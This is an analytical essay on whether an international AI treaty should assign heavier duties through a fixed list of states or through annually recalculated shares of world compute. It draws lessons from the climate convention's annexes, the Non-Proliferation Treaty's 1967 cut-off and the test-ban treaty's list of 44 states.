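# Fixed Country Lists and Annually Recalculated Compute Shares in AI Treaties

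## What do fixed tiers and recalculated compute shares decide in a treaty?

An international agreement on advanced AI could place heavier duties on some states than on others, such as more inspections or a larger share of the cost. If those duties depend on compute, meaning computing power for AI, negotiators have to decide how the agreement will identify the states concerned. They can name the states in the text, as Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention does with industrialised countries, and the list then stays fixed until the parties amend it. Or they can include a formula and rerun it every year on new data. Both methods can select the same states at signature, but their results diverge later as states build data centres at different speeds.

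### A gigawatt data centre after signature

Suppose State A has 20,000 AI chips when it signs a treaty, and three years later a one-gigawatt data centre opens on its territory. Developers are planning sites of that size in the Gulf.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so comparing states requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the processing speed of a given set of AI chips. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts one H100 at 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second at 16-bit precision. It gives the chip's power draw as 700 watts, so a gigawatt would run about 1.4 million H100s if all of it went to the chips. The true figure for a given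 site, in H100-equivalents, could be higher or lower, because cooling and networking use some of the power while newer chips do more work per watt.

A state's compute here means the capacity of the AI chips installed there, and its compute share is that capacity divided by the world total at the same date. Suppose the treaty has an upper tier of states that all carry the same heavier duties, and the threshold for entering it is 3% of world compute. The table adds a second state, B, which starts above the threshold. The table's figures are invented, except for the conversion of a gigawatt into chips.

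| H100-equivalents | At signature | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 10 million | 40 million |
| State A | 20,000 (0.2%) | 1.45 million (3.6%) |
| State B | 400,000 (4%) | 600,000 (1.5%) |
| Amount equal to 3% | 300,000 | 1.2 million |

If the treaty uses a fixed list based on the figures at signature, B is on it and A is not. Three years later, A has more than twice B's compute but still has the lighter duties. Both states' duties are out of date, because the same rule applied to current data would assign them differently. Only an amendment can change them.

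With a recalculated share, A enters the upper tier at the first recalculation after its chips are running, and B leaves, both without a vote. But A's tier also depends on how much other countries have built. If the world total had reached 60 million, the same data centre would have left A at 2.4%, below the threshold. B loses its upper-tier duties even though it added 200,000 H100-equivalents, which the drafters may not have intended. The example also counts every chip on A's soil towards A's share, even those that a foreign company owns, and the drafters would have to decide whether the treaty should do the same.

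### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In environmental law, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities holds that states may share an obligation and still owe different things under it. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, traces the principle to the Rio Declaration of 1992, which gave two grounds for asking more of developed countries: the pressure they put on the environment, and the technology and money they have. The climate convention of the same year added the words "respective capabilities". Its preamble acknowledges that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries, but Article 3, which states the principle, does not mention contributions to the harm. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added "in the light of different national circumstances". States have argued ever since over whether past emissions count and whether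 the categories of states can change. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice listed historical and current emissions among the grounds for differentiation, along with current capabilities, and held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" but depends on its present circumstances.

The opinion concerns climate change and would not bind the drafters of an AI treaty, but it does lend weight to the view that a differentiated regime should follow circumstances as they change. Compute could serve as a stand-in for either of the Rio grounds, since a state with many chips could be used to train a dangerous system and can probably pay for inspectors. However, a rich state may have few chips, and a poorer one may host a foreign company's data centre, so a state can meet one ground without the other. The parallel with emissions is also imperfect.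 Greenhouse gases accumulate, so a state's past emissions are still doing harm, whereas a count of installed chips leaves out the models a state's companies have already trained.

### Three choices that are easy to run together

Proposals for compute tiers combine decisions that negotiators could make separately. The choice between a list and a formula determines whether tiers are recalculated after signature. A list may come from a formula run once, as with A and B, or it may have no numerical basis.

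A separate choice is whether to set a threshold as a share or an absolute amount. At signature, 3% of world compute and 300,000 H100-equivalents are the same threshold. Three years later, B's 600,000 H100-equivalents are less than 3% of world compute but twice the absolute threshold. Shares suit the division of something fixed, such as a budget or a set of votes, where one state's portion has to fall if another's rises. They suit a physical danger less well. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would have to find old chips as well as track new ones because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion of the world's stock. The same reasoning applies to B, whose chips can do just as much no matter how many chips other states build. The weakness of an absolute threshold is that more states cross it as chips multiply, so a tier designed for a few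 large powers keeps growing.

Negotiators must also decide whether a tier brings duties, such as inspection, reporting and payment, privileges, such as votes and permitted capacity, or both. A state will usually prefer to stay below the threshold for duties, but it will want to be above the threshold for privileges, or in the favoured class, as when the United States sorted countries into tiers for chip exports in 2025. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, one tier brings both, since the members of the governing council pay the whole regular budget and can each veto decisions. An objection to one of these choices need not apply to the others. Someone who dislikes frozen lists may not object to absolute amounts, and a formula that divides costs fairly may be a poor way to allocate votes.

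### AI treaties and drafts so far

No publicly known AI treaty in force assigns duties by national compute. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas count it among the first binding instruments in the field. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to set up an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai.

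Pressure for something broader has grown since. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). A framework convention is a treaty that sets general obligations first and leaves the detail to later protocols. The same month 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). They did not include the United States or China, and any treaty based on compute would need both. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants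 wanted shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Granting this privilege to states with little compute would require some way to measure which states qualify.

The most detailed drafts come from people who want to stop or closely supervise the training of the most powerful systems. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. Under their draft, no party may allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (the total number of operations in the run), and a run above 10²² needs approval and monitoring. The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as leading systems of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they estimate took 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (a measure of computing speed), worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared facility open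 to inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same main limits but different institutions.

These limits apply to runs and clusters wherever they are, and the paper's arithmetic helps explain why. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days. On the same assumptions, state A could have reached it in about 14 hours with the 20,000 chips it had at signature, when its share of world compute was 0.2%. If the aim is to stop particular training runs, a state's rank is almost irrelevant, and a treaty that left states like A with light duties would miss the runs these drafters most want to prevent.

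Two other proposals reach a similar position from milder premises. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional treaty" under which models above a compute threshold would be audited, and development would pause if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. The treaty would need the United States and China as parties to work, but the recommendations do not sort states by compute. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would limit binding rules to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The proposal is modelled on bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed common standards only for banks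 whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Stauffacher argues that rules should depend on what a system can do, not on who built it, because rivals can accept a rule that treats American and Chinese models alike. In exchange for the safety rules, states without frontier AI would get help with access, for example through pooled regional compute.

All four texts provide for thresholds to change, mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of about 4×10²² FLOP would achieve what had taken 10²⁴ FLOP. Proposals differ on how often to review the thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), one of the earlier drafts, called for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, according to Scholefield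 and colleagues, who also report that other researchers have suggested revisions every couple of months.

| Draft | What triggers the main duties | Who revises the threshold | Where the draft singles out states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Director-General for 30 days, then the council, where each member has a veto | The United States and China are the first council members |
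| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Runs from 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Director-General for 30 days, then a council majority | Five of 15 council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a threshold still to be set | AI safety institutes | The United States and China must take part |
| Stauffacher | Systems above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with demonstrated capability | The UN's scientific panel on AI reviews it at fixed intervals | Access support for states without frontier AI |

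Such revisions change a limit for every party at once, whereas a recalculated share moves individual states from one class to another. The drafts distinguish between states mainly in their institutions, where they do so by name. The council in the paper starts with the two leading AI powers, and its members can admit others. The website version gives seats to the group of five states that the UN Charter fixed in 1945, with the other ten members elected with regard to geography. Its budget comes closest to a formula, because contributions follow a scale derived from the one the UN uses to divide its own costs.

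If negotiators added a fixed list of high-compute states to either of the longer drafts, moving state A onto it later would depend on the amendment clause. Under the paper's version, the council could add A by consensus, with or without A's agreement. Under the website version, any single party can block a change to the main text, so A could keep itself off the list. A list in an annex would be easier to update, because the conference of all parties can revise annexes when the council recommends it. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single, specific AI treaty might lock in its rules for decades, because states have found multilateral treaties hard to amend. They see a framework convention as more flexible, but protocols can be slow too. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate convention's first, took effect 11 years after the convention itself.

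The lack of any ranking in these drafts is weaker evidence against compute shares than it may look, because the drafts mostly set out prohibitions, which can be the same for everyone. Dividing up costs or inspectors' time is a different problem, and uniform treatment produces odd results for inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) a year in any one state, whether it has one small cluster or half the world's chips, unless the council changes the number. The data for a limit based on each state's chips would already exist, since both longer drafts require every party to register the type, number and location of the chips in its clusters, and to update the register at least every 90 days.

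## Why has the climate convention's list of countries hardly changed?

For more than thirty years, the 1992 climate convention has named the states with greater obligations. Its main list, Annex I, began with 35 states and now has 42. Two of the eight additions replaced Czechoslovakia when it split, and the other six are small European states. No state that still exists has left the list. Several larger countries asked to join or leave, and how the parties handled those requests explains most of the list's stability.

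### Where the names came from

The United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992) contains the convention as negotiators adopted it on 9 May 1992. Annex I listed the European Community and 35 states. Twenty-four were the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. The other 11 were formerly planned economies in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, which the text describes as in transition to a market economy. Annex II listed only the Community and the 24 OECD members.

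All parties took on general duties, such as publishing inventories of their emissions. Annex I parties also had to adopt policies to limit their greenhouse gases and report on them, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The transition economies got some latitude, including over the base year for measuring their progress. Annex II parties had to cover the full cost of developing countries' reports and the agreed extra cost of their climate measures, and help them with technology and adaptation. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol turned the emissions aim into binding numerical targets for the states in its own Annex B, which is nearly the same as Annex I.

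The negotiators thus relied on OECD membership and set no threshold for income or emissions. Turkey, for example, was put in both annexes because it was a founding member of the OECD, and it would have had to pay for other countries' measures. Yet according to its position paper, in UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021), it emitted 3.88 tonnes of greenhouse gases per head at the time, the lowest figure on the list, against an Annex I average of 14.37. The lack of criteria also made the list harder to update later, because nobody could show that a state had crossed a threshold.

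### How a state gets on or off

Article 4.2(f) required the parties to review both lists by the end of 1998 and to amend them "with the approval of the Party concerned", but it scheduled no further review. Any party can still propose a change under Articles 15 and 16. The proposal must reach the other parties at least six months before the annual conference of the parties (COP), which tries to agree by consensus. If consensus fails, a three-quarters majority of those voting can adopt the amendment. In practice the parties are reluctant to vote, and Allan, in *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance*, describes consensus as the rule for decisions under the convention.

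Once the conference has adopted a change to an annex, bringing it into force is fairly easy. The change takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, notifies the parties, and it binds every party that has not objected in writing. Changes to the main text are much harder to bring into force, because three-quarters of the parties must formally accept them before they bind anyone.

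Under these rules, a country in effect moves onto or off the Annex I list only if its government asks and no important group of countries objects. A state that does not want to be in Annex I can withhold its approval, and even if the approval rule applied only to the 1998 review, the state could still opt out under Article 16. A state that wants to move needs nearly every other state to agree, or at least not to object. Under Article 4.2(g), a state outside Annex I can declare that it intends to be bound by the same emissions duties, but the declaration does not add it to the list.

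### Who has tried to move

| State | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia, Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Slovakia, Slovenia | To join Annex I | Adopted December 1997, in force August 1998 |
| Turkey | To leave both annexes | Left Annex II by a decision of 2001; still in Annex I |
| Argentina | A voluntary emissions target, 1998 | Developing countries opposed it; no change |
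| Kazakhstan | To join Annex I, from 1998 | Treated as an Annex I party under the Kyoto Protocol only |
| Belarus | A target in Kyoto's Annex B | Adopted 2006, never in force |
| Malta | To join Annex I | Adopted 2009, in force 2010 |
| Cyprus | To join Annex I | Adopted 2011, in force 2013 |

The successful requests to join had little effect on other countries. UNFCCC's *Amendments to the List in Annex I* (1997) records that the six states in the 1997 round had all approved the change, which took eight months to come into force. Malta and Cyprus had joined the European Union in 2004 and already had climate duties under its law, so their joining the list did not suggest that China or Brazil would be next.

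In 1998, Argentina and Kazakhstan both proposed to take on emissions targets. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, report that other developing countries fiercely opposed this, fearing a precedent that would end in commitments for everyone. Argentina had another difficulty, which Castro and Kammerer (2021) explain in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*. Neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol had a provision for voluntary targets by states outside Annex I, so Argentina could have had a formal target only by moving into Annex I, which might have put its development aid at risk. In 2001 the parties accepted that Kazakhstan would count as an Annex I party for the purposes of the protocol once it ratified, while remaining outside Annex I under the convention.

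Belarus had been in Annex I since 1992, but it had not yet joined the convention when the Kyoto targets were negotiated, so it had no target in Annex B. It asked for one, and in Nairobi in 2006 the parties agreed to a cut of 8% from 1990 levels. But Annex B follows the stricter procedure, so three-quarters of the protocol's parties had to accept the amendment, and far too few had done so when the first round of targets ended in 2012. Some governments also had reason to hesitate, because emissions in Belarus had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, and a target measured from 1990 could have given it spare emission permits to sell without any new effort.

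Turkey's case took the longest. It refused to join the convention while it was in Annex II. Only parties can propose amendments, so Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed in the 1990s to remove Turkey from both annexes. After that failed, Turkey narrowed its request to Annex II, and the parties agreed at Marrakesh in 2001. UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II* records the decision, which also invited parties to recognise Turkey's "special circumstances". Turkey joined in May 2004, twelve years after the convention had listed it.

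In further decisions in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014, the convention's parties repeated that Turkey differed from the other Annex I countries and encouraged support for it. *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, an official Turkish account, complains that Turkey still could not draw on the Green Climate Fund, the convention's main fund for developing countries, although it could use the older Global Environment Facility. Turkey gave its "unfair status" as the reason for not ratifying the Paris Agreement in *A Statement of the Presidency on the Republic of Turkey's Position* (2020). It ratified the agreement in October 2021, but its 2019 and 2021 requests to leave Annex I failed.

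The issue came up again when Turkey and Australia competed to host the 2026 climate conference, COP31. According to sources quoted in Carbon Pulse's *COP30* (2025), Turkey was at one point willing to drop its bid in exchange for removal from Annex I, and Australia offered diplomatic support for the removal. Australia could not have secured this alone, because removal would have required an amendment and probably the consent of every party. Turkey instead got the conference and remains in Annex I.

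### Why states outside the list defend it

*The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) attributes the difficulties of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Turkey to a combination of onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity, such as those over Belarus's spare permits. It recommends easier rules for amending Annex B so that willing states could join. Easier rules would probably have helped Belarus, whose amendment the parties had already adopted. They would have helped Kazakhstan less under the convention, where it met resistance from other developing countries at an earlier stage.

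Castro and colleagues tested whether the list had strengthened that resistance. Countries in the same annex tend to have similar incomes and emissions, so they might support one another even without the list. The researchers coded published summaries of about 90 days of negotiations between December 2007 and December 2009. They counted how often each of 173 countries and coalitions spoke in support of nine prominent participants: the EU, the United States, Russia, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Tuvalu, the African Group and the alliance of small island states. They then compared states inside and outside Annex I, controlling for income, emissions, population, vulnerability to climate change and other characteristics.

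Annex I membership still mattered for seven of the nine. Annex I countries supported Russia's statements at a rate about four percentage points higher than otherwise similar countries did, which is a big difference because most countries supported almost nobody. They were less likely to support China, India, Tuvalu, the African Group and the island states. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, the effect was not statistically significant. The records cover only meetings open to observers, and the hard bargaining usually happens elsewhere, so the study measures public alignment more than final positions.

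The study offered several possible explanations. States in the same group might come to trust each other through years of joint meetings, or might have a shared benefit to protect. Castro and Kammerer tried to distinguish between these explanations using a longer record of 58,461 interactions between pairs of countries or coalitions from 1995 to 2013. The predicted probability that an interaction would be cooperative was 7 to 27 per cent higher for members of the same annex, depending on the group and the topic. If trust were the cause, cooperation within each group should have grown over the years, but it did not. Pairs of states outside Annex I did cooperate more when the subject was emissions cuts, from which the list exempted them. Pairs inside Annex I showed no comparably clear pattern.

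That suggests the exemption is the main reason for the bloc's cohesion. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody can observe the same negotiations without an Annex I, and developing countries were already organised in the G77, their main negotiating group, long before 1992. When the researchers controlled for G77 membership, the effect of the annexes weakened but did not disappear. A compute tier could have a similar effect, because states below the threshold would share an interest in keeping it where it was, even if they agreed on little else about AI.

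### How far the list has drifted

Countries outside Annex I produced about a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in the early 1990s and now produce about two thirds. China accounts for much of the change. It became the largest emitter in 2007, according to figures that Castro and colleagues cite. By Turkey's count in 2021, half of the ten largest emitters and nine members of the G20 group of major economies were outside Annex I.

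The incomes of individual countries have also changed a great deal. In 1992 South Korea and Saudi Arabia had lower incomes per head than Greece, one of the poorer states in Annex II, but both have since overtaken it. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were already richer than Greece in 1992, and the gap has widened. Türkiye's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) gives Turkey's output per head as $10,622 in 2022. Each of those five unlisted states had about three times that or more.

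The pattern in emissions per head is less uniform. South Korea's have risen sharply since 1992, while Greece's have fallen. Qatar and the UAE already emitted more carbon dioxide per head than the United States when the list was drawn up, so the list was a poor guide to their emissions from the beginning. Both still emit more per head than the United States, although their figures have come down as their populations have grown.

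The two groups still differed on average fifteen years after the convention. Castro and colleagues give mean national income per head in 2007, adjusted for prices, as about $33,600 in Annex I and $7,800 outside it. Mean carbon dioxide emissions were 9.9 and 3.9 tonnes per head. These averages are rough because they treat the EU as a single member and include negotiating coalitions. The ranges also overlapped widely. Ukraine, inside Annex I, had an income per head of $6,830, while Qatar, outside it, had $78,851. A state's place on the list was therefore some indication of its circumstances, but a bad basis for deciding what that state could afford.

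How many names are out of date depends on the rule used to judge the list. If negotiators reran the 1992 rule today, they would add South Korea, Mexico, Chile, Israel, Colombia and Costa Rica, which have since joined the OECD but are still outside Annex I. They would not add Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE, because none of them belongs to the OECD. Turkey would stay on the list. Rerunning a rule keeps a list current only by that rule's standard, and in this case it would repeat the original mistake of using OECD membership as a measure of wealth or emissions.

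### The case for leaving the list alone

In May 2011, Russia proposed adding a sentence to the convention that would require periodic reviews of the country lists in both annexes until the convention had met its objective (UNFCCC, *Proposal from the Russian Federation to amend article 4, paragraph 2 (f)*, 2011). A listed state would still have had to approve any change to its own status. Canada pointed out that the amendment would not force any country to change annex.

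Even so, the debate at Doha in 2012 was largely between Annex I countries and the rest. *Deep divide over Russia's proposal to amend Convention*, Chee's account for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation critical of rich countries' climate policies, reports the arguments. The United States, Australia and Canada backed Russia, arguing that the world had changed since 1992. Saudi Arabia answered that two decades of change could not be compared with 150 years of emissions since the industrial revolution. Singapore and India also appealed to historical responsibility. Iran feared that a review would help developed countries evade their commitments. China said that the existing procedure already worked, citing the addition of Malta and Turkey's removal from Annex II. Turkey replied that its removal had taken difficult negotiations and that an efficient procedure would have achieved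 it sooner.

Historical responsibility is a serious argument for asking more of early industrialisers, but a weaker one for choosing these particular countries. A list based on past emissions would hardly have included Turkey from the start, and it would need revision as newer emitters added to their totals. The argument supports a formula that counts cumulative emissions, under which many developing countries would still have much smaller obligations than the United States or Britain.

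The complaint about broken promises applies more directly. Under Article 4.7 of the convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries provide the money and technology they promised. Developed countries have often fallen short. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada left it. UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* notes that Russia and Japan announced in December 2010 that they would not take targets for the protocol's second period. Russia did so less than six months before it proposed the review. Developed countries also promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but they reached that sum two years late. A developing country could therefore reasonably suspect that a review of the lists would give it new duties before the listed states had kept their promises.

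The parties never decided on Russia's proposal. They could not agree on it in Paris in 2015, and according to the Third World Network, Russia asked a year later to put it on hold. It was still on the agenda at COP28 in 2023.

### How the Paris Agreement went round the list

During the Doha debate the United States suggested that the annexes might survive but become less important for emissions cuts, which is roughly what happened. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party submits its own national plan for limiting emissions. Developed countries should have targets that cover their whole economies, while developing countries have more freedom over the form of theirs. The agreement uses the words "developed" and "developing" but does not define them or refer to the annexes.

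Ott, Obergassel and colleagues (2014), in *Climate policy*, describe how the Lima conference of 2014 nearly failed over what they call the "firewall" between the annexes. Industrialised countries wanted to state that responsibilities evolve. A group including China, India and Saudi Arabia refused because they thought this would rewrite the convention. The parties settled on a phrase about different national circumstances, borrowed from a recent US–Chinese statement, which each side could read in its own way.

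One drawback of the change is that each state now chooses its own target, and no other party can make it choose a harder one. The difference from Kyoto is smaller than it seems. Allan, drawing on work by Depledge, notes that developed countries also picked their own Kyoto targets, which they handed in on paper in the last hours of the talks. But those targets became legally binding, while a party to the Paris Agreement has no legal duty to achieve the target in its plan.

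Turkey made use of the looser terms when it signed the Paris Agreement as a developing country, even though it was in Annex I. More recently Türkiye, as it is now officially called, has asked to apply the reporting flexibility that the Paris rules offer to developing countries with limited capacity. It has thus obtained part of what it wanted without changing annex. The parties never agreed on which countries had become developed, but they made the question matter less for emissions. They have not adopted proposals to settle it with an index of income and emissions.

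### Who pays

Finance was harder to treat this way, because a fund needs identified contributors. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide finance and encourages others to do so voluntarily. In practice, the countries expected to pay are still largely those in Annex II. At Lima, developed countries had demanded that every country in a position to pay should do so, but the final decision only recognised "complementary support" from others.

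The same dispute dominated COP29 in Baku in 2024, where the parties had to replace the $100 billion goal. The EU, the United States and others wanted China and the rich Gulf states to share the cost. Those states objected to an obligation, which would have meant accepting a developed country's duties, but not to paying itself. The UAE, for example, had pledged $100 million to a new fund for climate damage the year before. The parties settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead and contributions from developing countries remaining voluntary. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources.

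The settlement has not ended the argument. COP31 in Antalya closed on 22 November 2026 without its planned overall declaration. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), another account from the Third World Network, blames the EU's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. It adds that many developing countries found the draft too weak on finance but would have accepted it. By this account, finance did not cause the declaration to fail, although *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes widening rifts over it.

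The United States, the largest economy in Annex II, announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the convention. Its separate exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the exit from the convention is due in 2027, which fits the year's notice that Article 25 requires. Until then the United States remains a party with the duties of both annexes. Afterwards its name will stay in the annexes unless the remaining parties remove it, but it will no longer have those duties because they bind only parties. The other members of Annex II will go into the next round of finance talks without it.

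## When do states have good reason to fix a list?

Negotiators have fixed lists on purpose, for reasons worth considering, even though the climate convention's annexes make fixed lists look like a drafting mistake. If membership closes on a past date, no state can gain it by building up its capabilities. A treaty can also list the most important states and bind no one until they have joined. A fixed list also lets each government see exactly what it is accepting. Two nuclear treaties show how cutoff dates and required members work in practice, and ozone and shipping treaties show how much change governments will accept without ratifying it.

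### The nuclear cut-off of 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, distinguishes between states that have nuclear weapons and states that promise never to acquire them, but it does not name the states in either group. Article IX(3), reproduced in English in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. That date was eighteen months before the treaty opened, so no other state could qualify by testing a device, and the definition has worked as a fixed list ever since. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state among them.

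Suppose the treaty applied the same test to current facts, so that any state became a nuclear-weapon state once it had exploded a device. The explosion would release that state from its promise not to acquire weapons and from its duty to open all its nuclear material to international inspectors. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear-weapon states to make weapons (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), but they could help the newcomer once it had changed category. Nobody could give it finished weapons, because the ban on transfers applies to any recipient.

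North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006. If the treaty had given nuclear-weapon status to any state that had tested a device, North Korea could have rejoined with the same status as the United States, and its neighbours would have had a legal as well as a military reason to follow. South Africa had secretly built six weapons, but it dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under the same rule, it could have joined with its weapons after a single nuclear test.

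The cut-off removes only the legal reward for acquiring nuclear weapons, and some states wanted them anyway. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have them, and none has gained the legal status. India did obtain one benefit of good standing in 2008, when the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from their rule against supplying states that do not accept full inspections. Nobody can say how many other countries would have armed themselves without the cut-off, since alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held them back. The argument for a closed date does not depend on that number, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would defeat its own purpose if it granted the status to states that acquired them.

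### The 44 states of the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions and imposes the same duties on every party. Its list, in Annex 2, instead names the 44 states that must all ratify the treaty before it can enter into force under Article XIV.

FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, explains how negotiators arrived at that number. Several governments, including some nuclear powers, insisted on ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states and the three "threshold states", India, Israel and Pakistan. Others would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or that contained only those eight. The negotiators therefore wrote a formula that would catch all eight along with many others. A state had to meet three conditions:

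- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed forum in Geneva that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996. The conference had decided to admit Israel and other new members the day before.
- It appeared in one of two tables published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, covering power reactors as of April 1996 and research reactors as of December 1995.
- It had formally taken part in the conference's 1996 session. This condition excluded Yugoslavia, which still had a seat although the members disagreed about who should succeed to it.

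The reactor criterion gave the list a connection to nuclear testing that the analysis calls "reasonable, albeit indirect". It also brought in Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, which had research reactors but no weapons. The annex lists states by name, so reactors built later do not change which states are on it. Belarus, a member of the conference in June 1996, has since opened a nuclear power station but is not on the list.

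Observers worried at the time that requiring all 44 ratifications would endanger the treaty, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the physicians' campaign against nuclear war. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* reports that India objected that the provision had no precedent and was contrary to customary international law. India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date. It refused to join a consensus in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three.

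Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026. But only 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified, and the other 144 ratifications, including Tonga's, don't count toward bringing the treaty into force.

| Annex 2 states that have not ratified | Position in 2026 |
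|---|---|
| United States | Signed; the Senate rejected ratification in 1999 |
| Russia | Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed only |
| India, North Korea, Pakistan | Have not signed |

The reactor data only partly explain why the treaty has not entered into force. Six of the nine holdouts belong to the eight states that governments had wanted from the start, so a list of those eight would also have blocked it. The formula added Egypt, Iran and North Korea, and any one of them could now hold up the treaty even if the great powers agreed. The parties cannot easily correct the list, because the amendment procedure becomes available only after entry into force. Ratifying states have met regularly since 1999 to encourage the rest to ratify, but those meetings have no power to waive the requirement that a listed state ratify.

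The requirement protects states from accepting a ban while their rivals remain free to test, and without that assurance some nuclear powers might not have signed. The treaty has also had some effect without being in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty's organisation runs a worldwide monitoring system and that only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. However, the organisation cannot yet carry out on-site inspections, and informal restraint on testing is under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Neither is known to have done so.

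The NPT was less demanding. It required ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 other states, and it entered into force in 1970. France and China, the other two of its five nuclear-weapon states, did not join until 1992, but the treaty bound the first three in the meantime.

### Agreeing to a rule without knowing its result

Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Ratification gives a government time to pass legislation and often requires a vote in parliament. A recalculated share would bypass these steps, since a state's duties could grow without a new decision. The state would have accepted the formula without knowing what share it would later produce. That share might rise because a foreign company built a data centre there, or because other countries retired old chips. With a list, a government knows its position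 before it signs. Turkey disliked its place in the climate annexes, but it could see what membership would require and stayed out until the terms changed.

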